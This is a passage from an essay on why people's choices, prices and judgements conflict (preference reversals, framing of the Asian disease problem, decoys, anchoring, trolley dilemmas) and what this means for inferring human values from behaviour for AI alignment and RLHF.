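# Conflicting human value systems: what inconsistent valuation means for learning human values from behaviour

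## What would it be for a person to have one consistent set of values?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often describe a person as having values that determine which of any two things she would prefer. On this view, her choices, the prices she names and the judgements she gives all reflect one underlying ranking. Psychologists have been collecting evidence against this view since at least the 1960s. The evidence matters to anyone who hopes to learn people's values from their behaviour, including the many researchers who have hoped to use this method to give AI systems goals that people would endorse.

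One interview shows the difficulty. In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein questioned a male college student about two bets from an experiment he had just finished. Part of the recording survives in Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, and there is a longer transcript by Lichtenstein and her long-time collaborator Paul Slovic. Bet A gave the student 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 in 36 of losing 100. The bets pay almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B.

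The student chose B over A all three times. When he had to price them, he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 for B every time. So he preferred B but thought A was worth more. Lichtenstein then walked him through the consequences. He agreed that he would pay 550 points for A, swap A for B, and "certainly" sell B back to her for 401. He would lose 149 points and have neither A nor B, and she could then repeat the trades. He saw the problem at once and conceded that the pattern "ain't so good", but he could not fix it. Cutting his price for A below 400 would misstate what he thought it was worth, and he would not be happier playing A.

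These answers may come from a single set of values, if the student does rank the two bets and either choosing or pricing distorts the ranking. He may instead have two ways of valuing a bet, which rank A and B differently. Or he may have had no ranking until Lichtenstein asked, and made one up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

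### Values, preferences, choices and utility functions

A value, here, is something a person cares about and would cite as a reason. The student cites one when he says that with B he is "a sure winner". A preference is a ranking of one option above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a survey of how several disciplines use the concept, treats preferences as an agent's comparative evaluations. People who share a value can have opposite preferences. For example, two people who care about their health may disagree over swimming and running. People may also hold the same preference for unrelated reasons.

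A preference can also cover one aspect of a thing or the whole of it. Someone comparing designs for a new building might favour one for its cost and another for its looks or its fire safety. Philosophers call these partial preferences, and they call the person's ranking of the designs, all things considered, a total preference. Whether total preferences follow from partial ones by some fixed rule is disputed, and much of the later discussion depends on the answer.

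A choice is an act that depends on a person's beliefs as well as her preferences. A student who picks a degree because she wrongly thinks it leads to a job has not shown that she likes the subject. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. "Valuation" here means any single expression of what something is worth to a person, whether a choice, a price, a rating or a judgement.

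A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. In this basic form, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same ranking as 300, 2, −5. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but the modern function only summarizes a ranking. Making the sizes of the numbers meaningful requires more information, usually the person's preferences between lotteries. We can set u(A) to 1 and u(C) to 0. If the person is then indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, u(B) is 0.7.

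### The conditions for consistency

Such a summary exists only if the ranking meets certain conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Her ranking is incomplete if, for example, she cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but does not think they would be equally bad. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she should prefer tea to cocoa.

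Invariance differs from the earlier requirements because it concerns how the question is asked rather than the options themselves. Tversky and Kahneman state in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation gives the same information as one who says that 10 of 100 die, so a patient's wish to have the operation should not depend on which surgeon she hears. The method of asking should not matter either. Lichtenstein's student broke this condition when choosing and pricing, two ways of finding out which bet he liked better, gave opposite results.

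No utility function, however complicated, can represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function for her would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). But the first two inequalities imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third. Conversely, if a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list that the person likes no better than it.

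The student's answers form a cycle of this kind, with a sum of money as the third option. He would pay 550 points for A, so he prefers A to 401 points. He would sell B for 401 points, so he prefers 401 points to B. And he prefers B to A. But this is a cycle only if his prices and his choices express the same ranking. Someone willing to give up invariance could say that he has one ranking for pricing and another for choosing, each free of cycles. This preserves transitivity, but an observer would then have two utility functions and no way to tell which is his.

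The best-known argument that people should worry about having cyclic preferences is the money pump, the game Lichtenstein played on the student. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents for each swap and keeps trading forever. The argument assumes that stamps and money can be combined into packages, and that however much the collector has already paid, she would still pay some further sum for the next swap. But real people stop, and the student noticed his loss in the first round and laughed about it. The money pump is therefore better evidence that cyclic preferences cannot guide a series of trades than that people who have them go broke.

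Some failures of transitivity look reasonable. Suppose someone who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Tversky and Kahneman therefore thought transitivity open to question, but they saw invariance differently. Theorists had relaxed other rules to fit people's behaviour, but all of them accepted invariance, and people still violated it. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should.

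### Reading preferences from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, so that economics could drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The resulting method is called revealed preference. If a person picks X when she could have picked Y, the observer records that X is at least as good as Y for her. With enough of these records, the observer can build a ranking, and then a utility function, without asking her what she thinks.

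Each condition matters when an observer infers a person's values from her choices. If she cannot rank two options but still has to take one, the observer will record a preference she does not have. Nobody can watch every comparison (a hundred options make 4,950 pairs), so the observer fills the gaps by transitivity, inferring that she prefers A to C from her preferences for A over B and B over C. Any inference from one occasion to the next also assumes that she would have chosen the same thing if the options had been described differently.

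Economists test whether choices are consistent using the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person picks X when Y is available, she should never pick Y and leave X from another set containing both. Sensible people break this rule too. Suppose a host offers a guest, Erna, the last apple in the bowl, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. An observer who applies the rule mechanically records that the apple is at least as good as nothing and that nothing is at least as good as the apple, and wrongly concludes that Erna is indifferent. She wants the apple and does not want to be rude, but a list of what she took and left shows neither value. The observer could fix this by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple", but then he has to know which features of the situation matter to her, which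 is what he hoped to learn from her choices.

Most economists have not fully accepted Samuelson's view. Many treat preferences as states of mind and choices as evidence of them, though others insist that a preference is only a pattern in choices.

Researchers have suspected at least three sources for any conflict among a person's valuations. Quick judgements may differ from considered ones, as when someone recoils from a medical procedure and approves of it an hour later. Incidental cues, such as a smell in the room, may influence a judgement without the person noticing. Psychologists call this priming, and many of its best-known findings have failed to replicate. Finally, some values may combine several factors that have no fixed ranking. A person who cares about fairness may care about need, desert and equal treatment, and may never have settled which takes priority. An observer can average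 out the random effects of cues, given enough data, and can perhaps discount hasty judgements if he knows which ones were hasty. But if the person has never ranked the factors, there may be no ranking for the observer to find.

### Why the question arose for AI

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that if an AI system could improve itself until nobody could stop it, its designers would first have to make it want what people want, and that human values are too complex for anyone to write down. They imagined a genie that literally enforces whatever moral theory it is given, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill space with tiny minds on an endless loop of bliss, and if told to minimise suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. They also cited a psychology experiment in which men picked the more attractive of two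 photographed faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Most of the men failed to notice and explained why they liked the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm held, partly on the basis of priming studies, that people misjudge the causes of their moral judgements as well. They drew further evidence from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Neurons in the primate brain encode how much an action is worth to the animal, but this value depends on the reference point and draws on at least two processes, a model-free one that relies on past rewards and a model-based one that works out likely results. They concluded that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify", and recommended looking to what people would want under better conditions.

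These strands support different claims. The swapped photographs suggest that people are poor at reporting their reasons, which is compatible with their having either perfectly stable preferences or hardly any preference between the two faces. The genie example shows that no simple theory captures what people want, but a utility function with a million terms could still be consistent. Only the material on competing valuation processes and shifting reference points bears directly on whether there is one ranking to find, and Muehlhauser and Helm themselves thought that a consistent function might underlie the inconsistent behaviour.

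Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thought utility functions had much worse problems than inconsistency. He objected that they treat preferences as "atomic units with no internal structure". This lets economists model behaviour without asking about reasons, but it leaves out much of what one would want to know. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. Three-year-olds who know that they will receive whichever tray of treats they do *not* point at often point at the tray with five and get the tray with two, but it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. A ranking of preferences also doesn't show how values change or how to extend them to new cases. For example, American law once held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme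 Court agreed. Sotala guesses that this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. One cannot reach that judgement without knowing why people had wanted to own the air.

A defender of utility functions could rightly answer that a rich enough function would include the addict's wish to be free of his craving as one more feature of the outcomes. But whoever builds the function must then know which features to include, which is the same problem as with Erna's apple.

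AI researchers have not agreed on an answer. In *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed what 22 AI safety authors had written about human values up to early 2019 and found theories that contradict one another. Some held that values exist in the brain whether or not anyone can observe them, and others that values appear only in behaviour. Economists disagree about preferences in much the same way.

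Most technical work has gone ahead without settling this question. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and several other institutions, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation.

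Those figures need to be read with some care. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cite at least one of four well-known papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. The four are among the founding papers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate or rank highly. The sample was therefore bound to be full of preferences, and Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is no surprise. It was also hard to judge whether a paper defines values. Pairs of readers agreed about 75% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance given how lopsided the answers were, so the 79% is best read as "most". Even so, most of these researchers were fitting a function to people's comparisons without saying what they took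 the comparisons to measure. They would have learned from the student's choices that he prefers B, and from his prices that he prefers A.

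## How much do valuations depend on how the question is put?

Lichtenstein's student was no oddity. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reported three experiments in which people chose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. They had predicted this and built the bets to bring it out. Every pair set a good chance of a modest win against a long shot at a large one. In one pair, the likely bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value of a bet, its average payoff over many plays, comes from multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results:

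- Likely bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

A person can reasonably prefer the likely bet because they dislike risk, or the long shot because they enjoy it, but their preference should affect the prices they put on the bets as well as which one they choose.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a likely bet and a long shot in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They picked the likely bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then asked more for the long shot. 127 of the students (73%) did so every time they had picked the likely bet. When students picked the long shot, they asked more for the likely bet only 6% of the time. They also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, and these ratings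 were as high when they went on to reverse themselves as when they didn't, so they weren't close to indifferent.

Careless answering can't explain these reversals if errors are as likely for one bet as for the other, though errors that favour one bet aren't ruled out. Suppose each student has a true ranking of the two bets but sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the likely bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out how often each combination of answers should then occur, and found that to fit their data, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295. But p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. If p were one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, whatever the error rates. The students made the predicted kind in 42.5% of all cases and the opposite kind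 in 3.1%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that the inconsistencies mostly run in one direction because pricing gives people a starting point. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss. She doesn't adjust enough, and the long shot needs the larger adjustment. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, gave this account some independent support. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the likely bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected choices but not prices.

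The second experiment also asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, and the predicted reversals fell to 27% of cases. Students in the first experiment asked an average of $3.56 more than expected value for the long shots, while buyers in the second offered about four cents less than expected value. So even two ways of naming a price gave different results. Reversals were more common with selling prices, where utility theory forbids them, than with buying prices, where it allows some because a buyer has to subtract what she paid from what she wins.

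Lichtenstein's student faced one of the pairs from the third experiment, in which 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They saw each bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before taking the final one. Six always made the predicted reversal when they had chosen the likely bet, and five sometimes did. In interviews afterwards, six of these eleven changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change their answers and said they reflected how they really felt.

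Preference reversals, if real, threatened economic theory. The abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) says that David Grether and Charles Plott designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested explanations that would have left economic theory intact, such as that the subjects had too little at stake, were indifferent between the bets, or distrusted the experimenters because they were psychologists. The reversals persisted when Grether and Plott controlled for these possibilities, and paying people according to their answers made reversals, if anything, more frequent. Lichtenstein and Slovic had meanwhile taken their bets to a casino in Las Vegas. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the casino's patrons also reversed their preferences, including on bets that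 lose money on average. Some later experiments with auctions did reduce the effect.

Grether and Plott wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest choices. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires, because the subjects responded to prizes and losses in regular ways, and one could predict which pairs would produce the most reversals. Their valuations violated invariance, as those of Lichtenstein's student had.

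### Lives saved and lives lost

Valuations can also shift when only the wording of the question changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. C and D have the same outcomes as A and B, but only 22% chose C.

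Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual student giving inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently with the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The wording affects the reference point, since people tend to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die". In a toy version, the value of saving n people is √n and the value of losing n people is −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8.2, so the certain option wins. But 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-thirds chance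 of 600 deaths to about −16.3, so the gamble wins. The theory also says that people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should, which makes the certain rescue look even better and the certain deaths even worse compared with the gambles.

The same pattern can lead people to choose a worse option over a better one. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. Most (84%) preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000, and most (87%) preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another 86 people, all chose the better one. A modified version of the two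 decisions with real payoffs produced a similar pattern of mistakes. It's hard to see this as two legitimate attitudes to risk, since nobody chose the worse combination when they could see both.

In a third set of problems, one participant in ten played for money. When the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 42% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman also described the same choice as a two-stage game. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose between these before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. The overall probabilities were the same in both versions, but the word "sure" made the $30 sound certain when it wasn't.

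The disease problem has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using the same computerised materials for every sample. They dropped the word "Asian" and replaced the United States with each participant's own country. Framing was among the ten effects that replicated consistently, but its effect was smaller than in 1981. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts the replication's plausible range at 53% to 67% of the original size. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an online record of attempts to replicate the 1981 paper, includes a large test of another problem from that paper. Of 7,228 participants, 49% said they would go to another branch of a shop to save money on a cheap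 item, but only 32% would go when the saving was on an expensive item.

Gaines's own replication failed. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to suppose that they were in charge of their state's COVID policy and that lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. The gap between the two wordings was about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. His data are slight evidence against the explanation that people ignore the wording when they take the question seriously. Among respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of COVID, the gap was about 20 points, though there were too few of them for a firm result. He also compared his result with eleven others from the same year, and most of those found an effect at least as large as the one Klein and colleagues had found, even when the question was about COVID. His wording may be a better explanation,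 because it repeated the figure of 600 when describing lives saved, which made the arithmetic easier to see.

Readers may also take the two descriptions to mean different things. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. On that reading Program A is better than Program C, so preferring it breaks no rule. When he added the word "exactly", the gap fell from 32 points (58% against 26%) to 16 (59% against 43%). But he had only about 38 people per group, and the drop could have been due to chance. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his procedure with about 98 per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running the experiment with that word in his classes for years. In two recent years, 63% of his students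 chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

So the disease problem shows that many people violate invariance in hypothetical choices, but not that everyone's view on public health depends on the wording. Even in 1981, more than a fifth of the students who read about deaths chose the certain option.

### One at a time or side by side

One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects, M. K., explained his reversals by saying he had priced the long shot differently because "it wasn't being compared with something". The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied the difference between judging an option alone and comparing it with another in a series of experiments.

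Hsee (1996) described two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay about $24 for the like-new one or $20 for the torn one, but people who saw both were willing to pay more for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing the dictionaries side by side makes the number of entries easy to judge, and it then matters more than the cover. Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and a fourth colleague reviewed many such reversals and called this explanation the evaluability hypothesis.

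The way a question is put can make people value less of something above more of it. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one set of dinnerware at a time valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though they could have thrown the broken ones away. The ranking reversed when people saw the sets together. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) lists further examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who see only one package of baseball cards tend to value ten good cards above the same ten with three poorer ones added.

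Invariance fails here too. For the dictionaries and the dinnerware, the side-by-side answer seems correct, because comparison supplies a fact people needed. In another of Sunstein's examples, it is less clear which answer is correct. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to rate the second higher when they see one candidate at a time and the first higher when they see both. Comparison may show them how much 4,000 jobs matter, or it may put a number in front of them and make it harder to keep thinking about honesty. An observer can't tell from the two rankings which of these happened. Developers who collect people's judgements of AI outputs also have to choose between asking them to rate one answer and asking them to compare two.

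Hsee's distinction between joint and separate evaluation also matters for the experiments on bets. In the classic experiments, people saw both bets together when choosing but saw each bet alone when pricing, so the task and the presentation changed at the same time. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien varied the two independently in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* Whether people were choosing or pricing, they preferred the riskier bets when they evaluated bets separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them jointly. If that holds generally, some of what Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed to pricing came from seeing one bet at a time, though the valuations would still conflict.

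### Arbitrary numbers and unwanted options

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether a number with no connection to a product could change what people would pay for it. They showed business students goods such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each item at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with high digits were willing to pay much more than students with low ones. The leading explanation is anchoring, in which people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed the same process for bets.

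Students still generally offered more for the better of two wines, whatever their digits. An observer would expect such sensible relative prices from someone with stable values, so he would have to see the same person with a different anchor to learn that the overall level was arbitrary. Invariance fails here because of the anchor, which isn't part of the question.

The evidence that arbitrary numbers shift prices is weaker than the evidence for the disease problem. Klein and colleagues confirmed that anchors affect guesses about facts, such as the population of Chicago or the height of Mount Everest. But those guesses are not valuations, and people who are unsure of a fact may reasonably suspect that a number in the question is a hint. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) repeated the pricing procedure and found very weak effects with ordinary consumer goods and none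 with lotteries. An arbitrary number can probably shift some people's prices for some unfamiliar goods, but these results don't justify assuming that prices in general are this easy to move.

The decoy effect is a change in people's choices caused by adding an option that almost nobody wants. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat ten minutes from work and a large flat forty minutes away. A third flat then becomes available, also forty minutes away but a little smaller than the large one. It has more space than the small flat, but there is little reason to take it because the large flat is bigger and no further away. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced experiments with choices of this form in 1982. In such experiments, adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it, which here is the large flat. The usual explanation is that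 people struggle to trade size against distance, so they look for a reason to prefer one flat, and the large flat's advantage over the decoy provides it.

Someone who chooses the small flat from a list of two and the large flat from a list of three violates the weak axiom of revealed preference if both lists include both flats, because she has chosen each one when the other was available. The flats are described the same way in both lists, so an observer can't attribute the switch to the wording.

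The decoy effect occurs under narrow conditions. In most demonstrations, people chose from a table of numbers, which makes it obvious that one option beats another. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that the effect mostly disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly. A person who visits all three flats may not notice that one is slightly smaller, or may find that she likes its kitchen. The effect is therefore good evidence about how people handle tables of attributes, but much weaker evidence about how they choose a home.

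### Do people make up their preferences when asked?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded from findings like these that people often have no ready-made ranking and instead form a preference when someone asks for one. The way the question is put partly shapes that preference. A price question makes people think in dollars, a comparison draws their attention to the contrast between options, and the word "die" sets a reference point for judging outcomes. If this is right, it can be a mistake to ask which of the two valuations is the true one, since neither existed before the question was asked.

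The findings don't all support Slovic's thesis equally. Someone could choose the likely bet but price the long shot higher because they had two settled ways of valuing bets, one for playing and one for buying and selling, or because they had a single ranking and were bad at arithmetic. The effect of arbitrary anchors is harder to explain in either way, since a settled valuation of wine wouldn't depend on the buyer's social security number. But this is also one of the findings that have replicated worst. The more dependable effects show that people's answers depend on the question, but not that people had no underlying values.

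People constructing a preference clearly draw on values they already had, such as wanting money and not wanting strangers to die. All 86 people took the better combination of gambles when they saw it, and shoppers given arbitrary anchors still paid more for better wine. But people seem to lack a fixed rate for trading one value against another, or a fixed point from which to measure gains and losses. The construction thesis is most plausible for things people rarely have to value, like lotteries with odds in thirty-sixths, and least plausible for things they buy every week.

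In *Rational framing effects*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) accepts that valuations depend on frames but denies that this is always a defect. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his feudal duty. Macbeth knows that bravely taking the throne *is* murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be appropriate, because each frame brings out a real reason that the other plays down. Macbeth cares about both loyalty and ambition, and no single description of the act captures both. Bermúdez also argues that people can deliberately reframe things to good effect, for instance to understand an opponent in a dispute or to resist temptation. A dieter who thinks of a slice of cake as the end of her diet may be seeing it more accurately than one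 who thinks of it as a slice of cake.

This is a good reply to the view that a change of frame always reveals confusion. But it doesn't cover the disease problem, and Bermúdez, who treats that problem as the simplest case, in which the frame merely prompts a response, doesn't claim that it does. One way to tell the cases apart is to see how people react when they learn that both descriptions fit the same act. Macbeth already knows that they do and is still torn. Gaines recounts that Tversky tried the disease problem on public-health officials, who reacted with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that their answers were inconsistent. They had no reason to offer for treating lives saved and lives lost differently.

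A defender of invariance can reply that even Macbeth's two preferences may be partial, each reflecting one value, like preferring one building to another on cost alone. If he has never decided how loyalty weighs against ambition, he lacks an overall preference rather than having a cyclical one. This seems the more natural description, since he must either kill the king or not, and reframing the deed doesn't settle which.

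The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He disputed the assumption that we can tell whether choices are consistent just by comparing them. Erna's apple is based on one of his examples. In another, a woman happily accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if he offers her tea or cocaine, she goes home. Adding cocaine, which she doesn't want, changes her choice between tea and going home, just as a decoy would, but she has also learned something about her host. Sen concluded that a pattern of choices is neither consistent nor inconsistent until we know what the person is trying to do.

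Sen's examples count against the weak axiom as a test of rationality, but not against stable values. Erna wanted fruit and wanted to be polite before she saw the bowl, and the visitor already disliked the company of drug users. Their choices change with the menu because they apply these same values to different options. Some decoy effects may have a similar explanation, as when a newcomer learns from a long wine list what wine usually costs. Frames can also carry information. A surgeon who chooses to talk about deaths may be hinting that the operation is dangerous, which the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) have called information leakage. It is much harder to find such information in a slightly smaller flat whose size and distance are printed in a table, or in the last two digits of a social security number.

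An observer can always make choices consistent by counting the options as different, as with Erna's last apple. Perhaps letting 400 out of 600 people die is not the same as saving 200 of them. But if he allows every such distinction, he can never find an inconsistency, and he can't predict anything either, because each new question will contain new options.

Asking people which distinctions matter to them may not settle it. L. F., another of the students who bet on the roulette wheel, told the experimenter that he priced bets by one model and chose between them by another. He granted that neither model was really accurate, but he thought them "sound enough" for betting and said he wouldn't change them. He may have had a reason for wanting to rank bets differently when pricing them, or he may just have got used to his answers.

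## Do quick and considered judgements express different values?

L. F., who priced bets by one model and chose between them by another, may not be unusual. Many psychologists think that people in general reach judgements in two ways: by intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, and by deliberation, which is slow and needs attention. Many of these dual-process theories also hold that intuition and deliberation favour different things, so that a person gives most weight to one consideration if she answers at once and to another if she thinks for a minute. A difference in speed alone would hardly matter to someone trying to learn her values, since she could consult the same values quickly or slowly.

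This is different from the weaker claim that deliberation corrects errors. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but if they check, they find that it costs five. The two answers don't express different values, because people wanted the right price all along, so an observer can discard the first answer. But when someone recoils from a medical procedure and approves of it an hour later, no calculation can show which reaction was the mistake. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, calls it a fallacy to assume that deliberation is correct by definition.

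In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys also argues that research in several fields gives no solid support to the "exclusivity" assumption that intuition can't produce some kinds of answer. To show that quick and considered judgements express different values, an experiment would have to find that people shift towards a different consideration when they think longer, in a case where their first answer wasn't just a mistake.

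### Killing one person to save five

The psychologist Joshua Greene built the best-known theory of this kind around two stories in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, you can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, although either act kills one person and saves five.

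Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which usually overrides the slower reasoning that five lives outweigh one. Diverting a trolley sets off a much weaker reaction, so the reasoning prevails. He calls approval of killing one person to save five characteristically utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone, and disapproval characteristically deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have better results. If Greene is right, an observer would conclude that people care about not doing harm if it recorded their snap judgements, and that they care about saving lives if it let them think first.

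A reanalysis undermined some of the early evidence for this theory. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of acts like pushing the man than to disapprove, as expected if approval required overcoming an emotion. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a few stories had produced the whole difference. In those stories the killing did little good, so almost everyone condemned it quickly. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, conceded that the effect was an artefact, but argued that a newer experiment gave better evidence for the same point.

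In that experiment, reported in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2007), Greene, Morelli and colleagues tried to disrupt deliberation. In one of the dilemmas the students read, enemy soldiers are searching the house where you and your neighbours are hiding, and your baby starts to cry. Unless you smother the baby, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby. In one condition, the students also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5 in a stream of digits running across the screen below the text. If approving of the killing takes deliberation, this extra task should make approval slower and rarer. It slowed approval but not disapproval. However, the students approved just as often with the task as without it.

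How often people approve matters more for identifying their values than how long they take, because a student who needs longer to reach the same answer hasn't expressed a different value. Greene's team suggested that the students were determined to push through the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objected that this makes sense only if the students already knew which answer they wanted. It also pointed out that the digits may have interfered with counting lives, which would slow only the people who were counting.

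Greene also divided the students by how often they approved of the killings. When they had no digits to watch for, those who often approved were quicker to approve than to disapprove, and those who seldom approved were quicker to disapprove. He took this to mean that some extra process speeds up habitual utilitarians. The pattern may also arise because people are quick to give their usual answer.

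Later experiments have had mixed results. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critical review of Greene's theory, describes one in which Trémolière and Bonnefon asked people to memorise a pattern of dots before reading a dilemma. When the killing would save five people, those with a harder pattern approved of it less often, as Greene would predict. When it would save 500, the pattern made no difference. This looks like good support for the theory, and dots are harder to confuse with the number of lives than digits are. But critics have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data, because only the people with a hard pattern responded to the larger number of lives. If weighing consequences takes deliberation, the number should have mattered less to them than to people with an easy pattern, who were freer to deliberate.

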